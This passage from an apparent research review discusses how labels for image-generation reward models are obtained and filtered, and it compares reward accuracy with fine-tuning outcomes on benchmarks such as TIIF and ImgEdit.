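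The second mistake does no harm if people supply the label, because the model then learns from a flaw it missed, but if the label comes from the same scores, training reinforces the error. Bai and colleagues took their pairs of generated images from datasets with human judgements, but they also write that they "rank each pair by their rewards", so it is unclear where the labels came from. The labels for at least the 300 validation pairs must have come from another source, because the model had ranked those pairs wrongly.

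One of these datasets was built for *HPSv3++*. It is well suited to fine-tuning because every pair comes from a single generator, Qwen-Image, but its labels depend partly on an older reward model, HPSv3. Annotators compared images for the same prompt, once for how well they followed it and once for appearance. *HPSv3++* then removed a pair if both HPSv3 and a vision-language model disagreed with the annotator. This removed about a third of the judgements on prompt following and 29% of those on appearance.

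Many of these were probably mistakes by annotators, but the filter also removes the cases where people see something that both models miss. The filter affects the test too, since the test pairs come from the filtered data. The new model was right on 88.1% of them for prompt following and 79.1% for appearance. If the removed pairs were included and the model were right on only half of them, these figures would fall to about 75% and 71%.

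Kao and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem. It uses the current rules to find pairs that are hard for them, but the labels always come from human choices. It also drops a pair after selecting it four times, since a pair that no new rule can fix may have the wrong label.

Another option is to create the difference deliberately. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) generates one image from the correct prompt and another from an altered version, and people check the pair. This gives a reliable label without relying on a score gap, though the images may also differ in other ways. Finer ratings can also help. For *Z-Reward* (2026), annotators rate images in half-point steps and can compare images for the same prompt before rating them, but a pointwise reward model trained on these ratings can't make such comparisons.

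### Accuracy within one generator

*Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on images from one generator. Five people rated how well images from the generator BAGEL matched their prompts, with ten images for each of 30 prompts. The researchers used these ratings to check how often each scorer correctly ranked two images for the same prompt, and did the same with existing human ratings of images from six other generators. One of the scorers, QwenVQAScore, is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "Yes" when asked whether the image matches the prompt.

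| Scorer | Images from six generators | Images from BAGEL |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 61.6% | 55.3% |
| ImageReward | 70.7% | 60.8% |
| PickScore | 71.8% | 65.1% |
| QwenVQAScore | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| One person against the other four | – | 94.4% |

PickScore and ImageReward were less accurate on BAGEL's images, as we would expect if images from a single generator are harder to rank. The BAGEL prompts may also explain the drop, because they target known weaknesses such as counting and text. The test left out pairs with nearly equal ratings, and people agreed on almost all the rest, so PickScore got about a third of fairly clear comparisons wrong.

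None of these studies tests whether a reward's accuracy on the most similar pairs predicts the result of fine-tuning. But the experiments by Kao and colleagues allow a comparison between accuracy on ordinary pairs and fine-tuning results. The table shows each reward's accuracy on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* and the average score of the generator tuned with it on two prompt-following benchmarks, TIIF and UniGenBench++, each with short and long prompts. AutoRule is an earlier method that gives all its rules equal weight.

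| Reward in training | Accuracy on human choices | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | – | 63.3 |
| HPSv3 | 59.4 | 63.6 |
| PickScore | 57.4 | 65.0 |
| AutoRule, from HPSv3 data | 59.1 | 66.2 |
| AutoRule, from PickScore data | 56.4 | 65.4 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, from HPSv3 data | 62.5 | 67.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, from PickScore data | 62.4 | 67.5 |

The two most accurate rewards gave the best generators, but HPSv3, the third most accurate, gave the worst. The least accurate reward did better than both HPSv3 and PickScore. All four sets of rules beat both preference models, so explicit criteria may help in ways that overall accuracy doesn't measure. One possible reason is that a generator can't raise its score on many separate rules just by making its images more vivid. The benchmarks also measure prompt following, which several of the rules check directly.

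In a similar example from image editing, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the same editor once with their own reward model and once with EditScore-72B, which is eight times as large. Their model predicted human choices between edited images more accurately, at 58.2% against 53.3%, and the spread of its scores fell by only 15% over 300 training steps, compared with 51% for EditScore. The two tuned editors still scored almost the same on the ImgEdit benchmark, at 4.52 and 4.51.
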